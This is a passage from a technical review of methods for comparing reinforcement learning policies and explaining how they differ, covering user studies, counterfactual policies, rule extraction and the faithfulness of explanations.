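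The score leaves out reward received within the window, so it can miss what a disagreement is about when that reward is what matters. In the gridworld with the ice, one agent correctly estimates a 5% chance of a penalty for stepping onto the ice, and goes right. A second agent estimates 50%, and goes up. With $h = 1$, the first agent is now on the ice and the second is in the top left corner. Before rescaling, both agents value the ice square at 10, because the danger has passed and the lock is one step away, and both value the corner at 8.1. The agents therefore appear to agree that going right was better, but they would give the same values if the true chance were 50% and the second agent were right, because the penalty falls within the window.

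### Picking the better Frogger player

Amitai and Amir's first user study used agents that differed in skill at Frogger, a game in which the player guides a frog across a busy road and then over a river by jumping on floating logs. They trained three agents on the same rewards: an expert that averaged 110,000 points, one with poor vision of oncoming cars that averaged 55,000, and one with half as much training that averaged 50,000.

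Seventy-four participants each compared all three pairs of agents and picked the better player in each pair. One group watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent. This version of HIGHLIGHTS chose states by the gap between the best and second-best actions, rather than between the best and worst. For each pair, the other group watched two DISAGREEMENTS videos that showed both frogs on screen together, with a different agent as leader in each video.

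The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on every pair. The paper shows the success rates only in a chart, but its first version also gave an effect size, the rank-biserial correlation. When each answer is either right or wrong, this correlation equals the difference between the two groups' success rates.

| Pair | Advantage of DISAGREEMENTS, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
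| Expert and poor vision | 49 | 0.000016 |
| Expert and half-trained | 49 | 0.000017 |
| Poor vision and half-trained | 24 | 0.018 |

Since recognition rates cannot exceed 100%, an advantage of 49 percentage points means that at most about 51% of the HIGHLIGHTS group recognised the expert, even though the expert's game score was twice that of its rivals. Guessing would have done about as well. Participants' comments suggested that they were misled by a single clip in which the expert's frog seemed to jump indecisively between logs. With only five clips per agent, one unrepresentative clip can make a summary misleading.

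The third pair is harder to interpret because the researchers averaged only ten games for each agent, and 55,000 and 50,000 are close enough that another ten games might have changed the order.

The study is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show which part of it helped. Each video had five clips, and both agents appeared in every DISAGREEMENTS clip, so that group saw each agent in ten clips while the HIGHLIGHTS group saw it in five. Amitai and Amir also slowed the DISAGREEMENTS videos down to make the two agents easier to follow. Starting both agents from the same state also lets viewers compare them directly, however the researchers chose that state. Adding a group that watched both agents from randomly chosen disagreement states would test whether the ranking helps.

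Participants didn't notice that they were doing better. The two groups did not differ significantly in confidence or in satisfaction with the summaries.

### Telling drivers apart by their priorities

In the second study, Amitai and Amir trained three agents with different rewards to drive on a busy highway. All three earned rewards for avoiding collisions. The ClearLane agent also earned them for driving fast and keeping away from the car in front, the SocialDistance agent for keeping away from all nearby cars, and the FastRight agent for driving fast in the right-hand lane.

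Forty-five people saw both kinds of summary, in random order, and answered questions about which trait was more dominant in each agent. The researchers left out the comparison between ClearLane and SocialDistance because the two agents' rewards were so similar.

When people compared FastRight with SocialDistance, they did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS ($p = 0.014$), but mostly because they did so badly with HIGHLIGHTS on one question. All the HIGHLIGHTS clips of SocialDistance happened to show it in the right-hand lane, where FastRight was supposed to be. On one question about ClearLane and FastRight, people did worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though not significantly ($p = 0.187$). In some of those clips, ClearLane had no traffic in its lane and drove faster than FastRight, so it seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance.

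Amitai and Amir concluded that their method, DISAGREEMENTS, was at least as useful here as HIGHLIGHTS, but finding no significant difference with only 45 participants is weak support for that. Most participants found the two methods equally beneficial. Among the rest, more found DISAGREEMENTS helpful and free of irrelevant material, but more found HIGHLIGHTS pleasing to watch.

Some of the "wrong" answers may have described the clips accurately. The researchers took the correct answers from the reward functions, but an agent rewarded for speed can still be the slower car in a particular stretch of traffic. A passenger would probably care more about the driving than about the reward function.

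The two studies differ as one would expect if last-state importance favours differences in skill. All three drivers disliked collisions, so the score would tend to rank disagreements that left one of them near a crash above those in which they only went to different lanes. But the studies also differed in their environments, questions and designs, and nobody has tested the same highway agents with a score that favours differences in preference.

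### Measuring what a disagreement costs

Last-state importance relies on the agents' own value estimates, which are least reliable in unfamiliar states. This matters more with two agents, because each has to estimate the value of the other's end state, which may be a state it would never reach itself.

An alternative is to run the simulator and measure what a decision changes. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, borrowed a technique that software testers use to find the faulty line in a program. They ran a policy for many episodes, and in each new state they had a fixed probability of replacing the policy's action with a simple default, such as repeating the previous action. They marked each episode as a success or a failure, for instance by whether it earned more than a certain reward. They then ranked the states by how strongly success was associated with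 keeping the policy's action.

To test the ranking, they kept the policy's actions only in the highest-ranked states and used the default everywhere else. In gridworlds, a pole-balancing task and several Atari games, the simplified policies did as well as the originals or only slightly worse, often while using the default action in 90% of the states. Ranking states by how often the agent visited them did not produce good simplified policies. In the pole-balancing task, for example, the pole was usually near the middle, but the important decisions came when it was about to fall.

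Pouget and colleagues tried only two defaults, a repeated action and a random one, but noted that the default could be a complete policy. If the default were the second of two policies being compared, the same procedure would rank their disagreements. A disagreement clearly matters if, in that state, 30 of 40 episodes succeed with the first policy's action and 12 of 40 with the second's. If 30 of 40 succeed with either action, a user could ignore the disagreement, even if it looks serious from both agents' Q-values.

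This ranking would require far more simulation than ten episodes per leader, and someone has to define success. Having to choose a definition can be useful when people want different things, because a user could rank the disagreements once by whether the car crashed and again by whether it arrived on time. A disagreement between a fast driver and a careful one might appear near the top of both lists, with a different driver doing better in each.

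### Disagreements that come from chance

Even an important disagreement may have nothing to do with the change a developer made. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the same algorithm trains several agents on the same task. Random differences in the starting network and in the order of the data can lead to agents that earn similar returns but behave differently. A developer who adjusts a reward and sees new behaviour may therefore be looking at the effect of chance. They measured a training algorithm's consistency by

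$$\mathcal{V} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\pi_j}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\big[D(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_j(\cdot \mid s))\big]\Big]$$

where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are policies from separate training runs, $D$ is a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, and $\mu$ is the mix of states that policies from all the runs visit. Averaging over that mix serves much the same purpose as swapping the leader.

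One of their theorems helps explain why disagreement states can be so common. It applies to agents that choose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where a higher "temperature" $\alpha$ makes the choice more random. If two agents' Q-values in a state differ by at most $\kappa\alpha$, then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities, a standard measure of difference, is at most $2\kappa$, so small differences in Q-values cause only small differences in behaviour.

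When agents always take the action they value most, a tiny difference in their values can make them disagree. Suppose that one agent values "left" at 5.00 and "right" at 4.99, and another has these values reversed. With $\alpha = 1$, both would go left about half the time. But DISAGREEMENTS requires each agent to always take its highest-valued action, so one always goes left, the other always goes right, and the algorithm records a disagreement.

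Hussing and colleagues used the theorem to train more consistent agents. Their method keeps two estimates of the Q-values during training and makes the agent's choices more random where the estimates differ. On 18 continuous-control tasks, it reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude and the variance of returns by around 50%, but needed somewhat more training data. Disagreements between policies trained this way would be more likely to reflect a deliberate change. A simpler precaution for a developer is to train a second agent on the old reward. If the two old agents disagree as often and as seriously as the old and new ones do, the new reward hasn't had much visible effect.

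A 2026 comparison of robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions, *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), used a similar kind of control. The question was whether two policies that both succeed at a task move the robot's hand differently, or whether the differences are no larger than one policy's own variation between starting states. The researchers took policy A's path from one starting state, $X_{A,s}$, and compared it with two paths from another starting state $s'$, one by A and one by B:

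$$\delta = d(X_{A,s}, X_{B,s'}) - d(X_{A,s}, X_{A,s'})$$

$\delta$ was positive when pooled over 2,584 comparisons, so switching policies added to the difference that came from switching states. This control doesn't account for chance variation in training, which would require several trained copies of each policy.

Disagreement clips alone don't show how often two agents disagree, because the algorithm selects them for their contrast. It can find five striking clips whether the agents disagree in 1% of states or 60%, so viewers should also see the percentage.

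### Has an update made the agent worse?

Comparing an old policy with a new one is especially useful when the user's own feedback produced the new one, because people tend to assume that their feedback helped. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested which demonstrations help users notice when their feedback didn't improve the policy.

The agent moved around a board with blue, green and red balls, lava and a goal. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red one, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for each step. Participants learned these scores and played three practice rounds. In each of five further rounds, they watched the agent play and corrected any action they disagreed with. The system then offered an updated agent. To avoid the delay of retraining, it chose from six policies trained in advance, each with different priorities.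 It considered only policies close to the current one and picked the one that agreed with the most corrections so far.

The study divided 280 people into four groups:

- The control group read that the agent had changed, and the system adopted every update automatically.
- The same-board group watched the old and new agents side by side on the board where they had given feedback.
- The random-board group watched them on a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
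- The contrast group watched them on the board where their scores differed most.

Everyone who saw a demonstration could then accept or reject the update. The researchers judged each choice by which agent scored higher on the feedback board and, separately, by which had the higher average score over all 18 boards.

Over all 18 boards, the contrast group chose the better agent significantly more often than any other group. On the feedback board, the same-board group did best, though its advantage over the control group was not significant ($p = 0.088$). The clearest differences appeared when the researchers separated helpful updates from harmful ones:

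| | Same board | Most contrasting board |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about a helpful update, judged on the feedback board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Correct about a harmful update, judged over all 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

The same-board group thus accepted 58% of the updates that made the agent worse overall. These decisions may have been reasonable given what people saw, because an update can improve play on the one board they were shown and worsen it on the others. Frost and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake after watching an agent only in the room where it did well.

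The contrast group rejected more of the harmful updates, but it was also slightly better at accepting helpful ones when the researchers judged them over all 18 boards, so being more suspicious of all updates can't be the whole explanation.

The p-values are probably too small, however. The researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic can't exceed the product of the two sample sizes. With 62 people in the same-board group and 73 in the contrast group, the maximum is 4,526, but the paper reports 24,771 for their overall comparison. The analysis must have counted each person's judgments from different rounds as separate observations, even though one person's answers tend to be similar. The difference between 42.0% and 72.7% is large enough that it would probably remain significant in a stricter analysis, but the same-board group's advantage over the contrast group on the feedback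 board ($p = 0.04$) might not.

Better choices about updates led to better final agents. The contrast group's final agents averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the control group, which could not reject a bad update. Participants then decided whether to play a last round for a bonus themselves or let their agent play it. The contrast group chose the agent most often, but only the difference from the random-board group was significant. In the contrast group alone, the people who let their agent play had better agents than those who did not.

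As with the Frogger summaries, participants' ratings didn't reflect these benefits. Overall satisfaction was about the same for all three kinds of demonstration, and the same-board group gave the highest ratings for how clearly it could see the way its feedback had changed the agent. Solomon and colleagues suggested showing both boards, one to make the effect of the feedback clear and the other to reveal what else had changed.

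### When nobody knows the true reward

The system in this study chose the most contrasting board using the true scores for balls, lava and steps, which also determined the correct answers. In practice, people often give an agent feedback because nobody has managed to write down what they want. A system that did know the true reward could average each agent's score over many boards and tell the user which agent was better. The 72.7% therefore shows how much a well-chosen demonstration can help, but not that a real system could choose one equally well.

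Even with the true reward, the board with the largest difference can mislead a user about which agent is better on average. Suppose an updated agent scores 1 point more than the old one on 17 boards and 6 points less on the 18th. Its average improves by $(17 - 6)/18 = 0.61$ points, but the demonstration would show the one board where it does worse. A user who cares about the average would probably reject a good update as a result, though one who cares most about avoiding disasters might be glad to see that board.

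Without the true reward, a system could look for the largest difference according to a learned reward function, or use DISAGREEMENTS and the agents' own Q-values. Both would tend to miss whatever the training missed. If the learned reward does not penalize lava, the scores may barely differ on a board where the new agent walks through lava and the old one goes around it. Agents trained on that reward would also value lava squares much like any others, so last-state importance would rank the disagreement low. Choosing the board where the agents' paths differ most would not rely on any reward, but it would also turn up many harmless detours. Solomon and colleagues did not test this approach.

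## Why do two policies differ, and how small a change would alter performance?

When two self-driving cars diverge at the same spot, a user can't tell from watching whether one drives worse or they have different priorities. A developer should retrain an agent that lacks skill, but if both agents are skilled and have different priorities, a passenger can choose between them. A developer may also want to know how much a policy would have to change to perform better or worse.

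### Separating preference from ability

*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, describes a way to filter out differences in ability. It collects disagreements much as DISAGREEMENTS does, except that the same agent always leads. From each disagreement state $s_d$, policies A and B run separately for $k$ steps and end in states $o_A$ and $o_B$. The method keeps a disagreement if it meets three conditions:

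1. Both agents are confident: after a softmax of the Q-values in $s_d$, the average of their highest probabilities is above 0.8.
2. Both agents see similar prospects at the start: $|V_A(s_d) - V_B(s_d)| < 0.1$.
3. Each agent is about as satisfied with its own result as the other is with its own: $|V_A(o_A) - V_B(o_B)| < 0.1$.

The last two conditions use rescaled state values, as DISAGREEMENTS does. If two agents' value estimates predict equally good results, and each agent then achieves such a result by its own estimates, the agents probably have different goals. If one agent's result is much worse by its own estimates, that agent is probably less capable.

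Last-state importance uses both agents' values for both end states, but this filter uses only each agent's value for its own end state. In the earlier example where both agents preferred the leader's end state, the leader valued its own at 0.8 and the disagreer valued its own at 0.2, so the filter would discard the disagreement as a difference in ability. In the example where each agent preferred its own end state, the values were 0.9 and 0.8. Last-state importance ranked that disagreement last, but it is right at this filter's limit for being kept.

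The weakness is that an agent's satisfaction depends on its own estimates. An unskilled agent that overestimates its prospects, as Witty and colleagues' agents did in unfamiliar states, could seem as satisfied as a skilled one and be mistaken for an agent with different preferences.

Like RACCER's fidelity cost, the confidence condition depends on the size of the rewards. It can't use the rescaled Q-values, because with five actions the highest softmax probability would then be at most 0.40, below the 0.8 threshold. With the original Q-values, an agent passes the threshold if its highest-valued action leads each of the other four by about 2.8. In the driving task that Gajcin, Nair and colleagues used, completing the manoeuvre earns 1,000, so a lead of 2.8 isn't a strong preference.

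### A cautious driver and a hasty one

In that task, a car in the middle lane has to merge into the right lane, where another car is driving at a constant speed. The penalty for a crash is 1,000. The car can drop back and merge behind the other car, or speed up and merge in front.

Gajcin, Nair and colleagues trained a cautious driver with no reward for progress, then other drivers with progress weights from 1 to 4. They compared each of these other drivers with the cautious driver, with a second driver trained on the same reward for the same time, and with a driver that had only a tenth of the training. The table shows how many disagreements passed the filter in 1,000 episodes.

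| Weight on progress | Against the cautious driver | Against the twin | Against the poorly trained driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1,490 | 0 of 2,910 | 0 of 2,691 |
| 2 | 182 of 2,779 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,001 |
| 3 | 216 of 2,464 | 0 of 1,843 | 0 of 2,006 |
| 4 | 927 of 2,756 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

The zeros in the first row are correct, because the driver with a weight of 1 also merged behind the other car. The drivers with higher weights merged in front. So the filter found differences in preference only where they existed, and it removed thousands of disagreements between twins. The paper doesn't report which condition removed these disagreements, so the reason may be unrelated to preference, such as the twins' networks giving different estimates for the same state.

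The filter probably also discards many real differences in preference. At a weight of 2, the driver already merged in front, but only 7% of its disagreements with the cautious driver passed the filter, compared with 34% at a weight of 4.

The method explains the remaining disagreements by comparing the two agents' end states one feature at a time. If a paired t-test finds a significant difference in a feature, a template adds that feature to a sentence about what each agent prefers. For a cautious and an aggressive driver, the generated sentence described the cautious one as preferring smaller values of $x$, $y$, heading and speed, and a larger steering angle.

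Those are all five features of the agent's own car, so the method left none of them out. A reader who knows that $y$ measures distance along the road can work out that the cautious driver is slower and further back. But the sentence doesn't mention the other car, so it misses the plainest description of the difference, that one driver merges behind that car and the other in front. It also doesn't give the size of each difference, and with hundreds of pairs even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Some of the listed features may be side effects rather than preferences, since a car in the middle of a turn has a larger steering angle anyway. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and did not test the explanations on people.

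### The state where switching costs the most

In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, Lee (2022) looks for a single state that best accounts for the difference in performance between an agent's policy $\pi_0$ and a baseline $\pi_1$. The agent follows $\pi_0$ until it first reaches a candidate state $s^*$, then either continues with $\pi_0$ or switches permanently to $\pi_1$.

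Lee calculates the effect of the switch from how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less:

$$K(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_{t+1} = s \mid s_0, \pi)$$

Multiplying $K(s)$ by the reward for entering $s$, and adding up over all states, gives the value of the starting state. Lee splits $K$ into the visits before the agent reaches $s^*$, called $L$, and those afterwards, called $M$:

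$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_s R(s)\,L(s) + \sum_s R(s)\,M(s)$$

The first sum is the same whether or not the agent later switches, so it cancels out. The impact of switching at $s^*$ is

$$I(s^*) = \sum_s R(s)\,\big[M_{\text{stay}}(s) - M_{\text{switch}}(s)\big]$$

The impact of a state $s^*$ is the discounted probability of reaching it multiplied by the gap between the two policies' state values there. A state with a huge gap therefore gets a low score if the agent rarely reaches it, whereas the HIGHLIGHTS score ignores how often a state is reached. The algorithm calculates the impact of every state and reports the highest. Because it doesn't take the absolute value, it looks for states where the baseline is worse. To look for states where the baseline is better, a user would have to swap the two policies.

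Lee tried this on a small board where the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for landing on a lava square and −0.04 for every other step. A fifth of all moves slip sideways. The agent's policy is optimal and keeps well away from the lava, while the baseline takes the shortest path. The gap between Q-values is largest on the square beside the lava, but the impact is largest on the square to the right of the start, where the optimal policy turns back and the baseline carries on. The agent reaches this square with a probability of about 0.155, and the gap in state value there is 0.191. Multiplying the two gives an impact of about 0.03. After switching policies there, the agent ends up in the lava roughly one time in seven.

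The example doesn't show that the new measure is needed, because comparing state values would have found the same square. Lee wrote that the gap in state values also picks the square beside the lava, but in the thesis's own figures the gap is 0.081 at that square and 0.191 at the one with the highest impact.

Another problem is that a state can have a high impact even if both policies take the same action there, because the switch is permanent and its impact includes every later difference between them. By Lee's definition, switching at the start should lower performance by 0.029, as much as switching at the chosen square, although both policies take the same action at the start. (The thesis lists the start's impact as 0, probably because the calculation leaves out starting states.)

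The second test, on blackjack, gives a clearer explanation, which a blackjack player could understand without knowing any reinforcement learning. The baseline copies the dealer, who takes cards until reaching at least 17. In the highest-impact state, the player has 16. The thesis gives the dealer's total as both 5 and 10, but the outcomes fit a 5. The optimal player stops at 16 and wins only when the dealer goes over 21, which happens 42% of the time. The player who copies the dealer takes another card, goes over 21 in 62% of cases and wins 25% of the time.

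Lee did not test either explanation on people. The method also requires a finite set of states and known transition probabilities, so it wouldn't work as it stands for an agent that takes camera images as input.

### The closest policy with a given return

Lee's user has to supply the baseline. COUNTERPOL, which Deshmukh, Srivatsan R. and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, generates a second policy from a target return. The user might ask what small change would raise a spacecraft's average landing score from 50 to 100, or lower it to 0. COUNTERPOL searches for

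$$\pi_{\text{cf}} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; |J_\pi - R_{\text{target}}| + k\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

where $J_\pi$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $\pi_0$ is the original policy, and $k$ sets how strongly the search favours staying close to it. This resembles the formula of Wachter and colleagues for loan applications, but it alters the decision-maker where theirs alters the application.

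The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is 0 if $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to actions that are likely under $p$. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the result.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between three actions that pay 1, 0 and 0. Its policy chooses them with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, so its expected return is 0.8. The target is 0.4. Any policy that meets the target must choose the first action with probability 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for the other two. The policy that stays closest to the original keeps their ratio of three to one:

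| | Action 1 (pays 1) | Action 2 (pays 0) | Action 3 (pays 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Closest policy with a return of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The KL divergence of the new policy from the original is $0.4 \ln 0.5 + 0.6 \ln 3 \approx 0.38$. COUNTERPOL measures it in the other direction, which gives $0.8 \ln 2 - 0.2 \ln 3 \approx 0.33$. Both directions give the same closest policy.

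The penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$ can stop the search too early. In this example, with $k = 1$, the formula is lowest when the first action has a probability of 0.55, because going further would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the distance to the target. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore replace $\pi_0$ in the formula with the current policy after every few updates and continue the search from there. In the example, a second round that starts from 0.55 reaches 0.4.

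Moving the reference does no harm here because the other two actions keep the same ratio. But in a task with many states, the last reference policy may be far from the original even if each one is close to the one before it, and the formula no longer penalises that distance from the original.

### Ordinary training with a different target

COUNTERPOL is closely related to trust-region methods, a common family of training algorithms that improve a policy in small steps and keep each new policy close to the last. Deshmukh and colleagues proved that the two are equivalent if the target is the highest possible return, $R_{\max}$. No policy can exceed that, so $|J_\pi - R_{\max}|$ is just $R_{\max} - J_\pi$. Minimising this plus the penalty is the same as maximising

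$$J_\pi - k\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the latest reference policy. That is a trust-region step with the limit on distance written as a penalty.

The proof also suggests a limitation. Asking COUNTERPOL how an agent could do as well as possible amounts to training it further and looking at the result. The result may well be informative, but it shows only what one training run would change, and another run might reach the same return by changing the policy in different ways.

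Deshmukh and colleagues tested COUNTERPOL in five simulated environments. In each of three simple control tasks, they took three policies from different stages of training and set three target returns for each policy. In all 27 combinations of task, policy and target, the counterfactual policy's average return was within the chosen tolerance of the target. For example, starting from a pole-balancing policy with a return of 368, the search produced policies with returns of 48, 246 and 454 for targets of 50, 250 and 450. The search stops only when the return is within the tolerance, so these results show that it reliably finishes.

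The researchers reported that targets nearer the original return tended to need fewer changes of reference, but their results include large exceptions. From an original return of 368, reaching 50 took 108 changes, while reaching 250 took 1,340. They did not report how far the final policies were from the originals, so the experiments don't show that the changes to the policies were small.

In the other two environments, the changes were visible. Under the original policy, the spacecraft started slowly, fell quickly halfway down and landed near the right-hand flag. With a target of 100, it came down more evenly and landed further left, between the flags. With a target of 0, it started fast, went into free fall and landed outside the flags. The two-legged robot originally walked with its right leg kneeling. With a higher target it walked upright and faster, and with a lower one it knelt more,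 dragged itself along and sometimes fell.

These descriptions are more useful than the policies' parameters, but the researchers wrote them after watching a few runs. COUNTERPOL itself outputs another neural network, which is as hard to interpret as the original.

### Small differences that add up

Two policies can have similar action probabilities and still behave very differently over time. Suppose an agent walks 100 steps along a cliff and never steps off, while an altered policy has a 0.02 probability of stepping off each time. The KL divergence in COUNTERPOL's direction is only 0.02 in each state, compared with 0.33 in the three-action example. Yet the altered agent has an 87% chance of falling before the walk ends. COUNTERPOL averages the divergence over visited states, so a longer cliff would make a fall more likely without increasing the measured distance.

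The divergence is infinite when measured in the other direction, because the altered policy does something the original never does. A user worried about new dangerous behaviour would probably prefer that direction.

Distance can also exaggerate the difference between two policies. If the second and third actions in the earlier example had exactly the same effect, swapping their probabilities would make no observable difference, but the KL divergence would still be 0.11, more than five times the figure for the cliff.

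A theorem in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an upper bound on the difference between two policies' returns, based on the distance between their action probabilities. The proof considers two policies that choose the same action with probability $1-\alpha$ at each step. The probability that they have made all the same choices after $n$ steps is $(1-\alpha)^n$, which in the cliff example is $0.98^{100}$, or 13%. Policies with equal returns can still behave very differently. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025), which trains an interpretable copy of a policy, therefore treats similar action probabilities and similar performance as separate goals.

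### Changes that fit in a sentence

Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, search for the policy closest to the original that keeps the probability of a bad outcome below a limit. Their definition of distance, which can favour changes people can read, combines the number of states in which the policy changes, the average change over all states, and the largest change in any one state.

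In the main example, an impatient customer applies for a loan and often gives up when the bank asks for changes to the application. The customer has a 41.1% chance of ending up without a loan and wants to reduce this to 20%. The method achieves this by changing the customer's policy in only one state. When the bank asks for changes, the customer now gives up 14% of the time instead of 70%, and otherwise resubmits. The largest change is therefore 0.56, and the average over four states is 0.14. Small changes in every state could produce the same average, but they would be much harder to follow.

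The sentence is readable because the states and actions already have names and the method counts changed states. It also leaves the bank's decisions unchanged, since the customer can't control them. The method has handled models with thousands of states, but it requires a complete model of the process, and the optimisation problem is hard to solve in general. Sometimes it may be more useful to change the situation, such as the bank's procedure. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) changes the planning scenario, whereas most earlier work changed the policy.

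In a single recorded episode, the number of changed actions can serve as the distance. Lally and colleagues use this measure to search for the fewest changes that would have reached a target reward. They also describe the reverse search, which looks for the fewest changes that would have made a successful episode fall short. The agent's success depended on the actions changed in this reverse search. This result is more specific than COUNTERPOL's when a user asks for a lower return, but it applies to one episode and not to the policy as a whole.

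### Comparing policies by their rules

Rules can describe a difference between whole policies. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from an agent's recorded decisions. One rule for a Pac-Man agent is to go north if there is a pellet to the north, a ghost to the west, and no wall to the north or west. Other rules describe actions the agent avoids. The method favours rules that are accurate, apply often, and use features that strongly influence the agent's choices.

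Tappler and colleagues compared Pac-Man agents trained with two common algorithms: DQN, which learns Q-values, and PPO, which adjusts action probabilities directly. After Pac-Man eats a capsule, the ghosts are "scared" for a while and he can eat them. At other times, touching a ghost ends the game. The researchers had noticed that the PPO agents chased ghosts recklessly and often ran into ones that weren't scared. They then counted how many rules mentioned ghosts and how many mentioned whether a ghost was scared.

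| Pac-Man level | Rules about ghosts: DQN | Rules about ghosts: PPO | Rules about being scared: DQN | Rules about being scared: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 82% | 78% | 60% | 21% |
| Medium | 72% | 67% | 45% | 24% |
| Original | 62% | 50% | 13% | 5% |

Both kinds of agent take ghosts into account, but the PPO agents' rules rarely depend on whether a ghost is dangerous. This is a likely reason for their recklessness that disagreement clips alone would not reveal. It suggests a lack of skill more than a preference for risk.

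The percentages are shares of rules, though, and one rule may govern far more decisions than another. The researchers also had to define avoided actions differently for the two algorithms, using the lowest Q-value for DQN and the lowest probability for PPO. This difference may account for part of the gap.

Rules can also show how a small, readable change would affect performance. Tappler and colleagues use known symmetries to extend an agent's rules to new situations, for example by rotating a rule about going north to apply to going east, and then force the agent to follow the new rule. If its reward rises, the agent had learned the right behaviour in one direction but not in the other. On a simulated highway, an agent following extended rules earned an average reward of 110, compared with 69 for an agent that trained for longer without them. Forcing rules on an agent does not work well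 with PPO, so the researchers could not test whether a rule about scared ghosts would correct the reckless Pac-Man agents.

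## How can one tell whether an explanation is faithful to the policy?

A rule about scared ghosts or a clip of a cautious driver can make sense to a reader and still be wrong about the agent. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for separating an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its decision. Researchers often confuse the two. The paper is about language-processing systems, but the distinction applies to policies too. If a judge uses a program to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, as in their example, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would rely on grounds that the program never used.

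People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they would already have to know how the model works, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against using people's success at a task as evidence. They imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

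They also advised against scoring explanations by answers that people consider correct. In reinforcement learning, those answers often come from the reward function, as in Amitai and Amir's highway study, so a participant who correctly understood the agent can still be marked wrong.

Observers can still help test faithfulness by making predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which is about language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes that an explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The test compares the observer's predictions, made with and without the explanation, to the model's actual outputs. Better predictions mean the explanation contains true information about the model. Worse predictions are harder to interpret, because people can draw a false conclusion from an accurate clip, as Frost and colleagues' participants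 did.

### Behaviour and reasons

An explanation is faithful to an agent's behaviour if the agent acts as shown. It is faithful to the agent's reasons if it identifies what the decision depended on. A genuine rollout is faithful to the agent's behaviour in that run, but it doesn't show the agent's reasons. In the gridworld with the ice, an agent that always goes right produces the same clip as one that weighs the ice against the detour, but giving both a red key would distinguish them.

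Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models reason in the same way if they make the same predictions. That assumption is more reasonable when the models agree on every possible input. With agents, the evidence usually covers only the states they visit, and the two gridworld agents agree in all of those.

Even with full control over the inputs, different tests of an agent's reasons can give different results. Suppose a self-driving car brakes at a red light while a pedestrian is crossing, and it would have braked for either alone. An explanation that cites only the light passes a test of sufficiency, because the car still brakes when everything else is removed from the scene. It fails a test of comprehensiveness, because the car still brakes for the pedestrian when the light is removed.

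*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) showed that criteria for faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. It argued that the choice of criterion must be justified by the explanation's purpose. Suppose a car stops at a red light while a pedestrian is crossing. An engineer should remove the light to learn whether a broken light sensor would have caused an accident, but remove the pedestrian to learn whether the car obeys lights on an empty road. The paper's analysis covers explanations that pick out parts of the input, though Shanklin and colleagues thought something similar might work for counterfactuals.

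Jacovi and Goldberg expected every explanation to be unfaithful in some cases, because an explanation simplifies the model. They therefore suggested measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks or kinds of input. An explanation of a driving policy could be accurate enough to rely on for motorways but not for junctions.

### How clips of real behaviour can mislead

COViz, DISAGREEMENTS and HIGHLIGHTS all show actions the policy itself chose, except where the method forces an action. Their clips can still mislead in at least five ways.

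| Source of error | What a viewer may wrongly conclude | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate simulator | The agent would get the same result in the real world | Replay recorded actions in the simulator and compare the results with the record |
| A handful of selected clips | The agent usually behaves like this | Add randomly chosen clips, and report how often the behaviour occurs |
| Short horizon | The alternative makes no difference, or is better | Double the number of steps and see whether the ranking changes |
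| Miscalibrated Q-values | These are the decisions that matter most | Run the policy many times from the chosen states and compare its average return with its estimates |
| Forced actions that lead to unfamiliar states | The alternative is bad in itself | Compare the states with those seen in training, and let a policy trained there take over |

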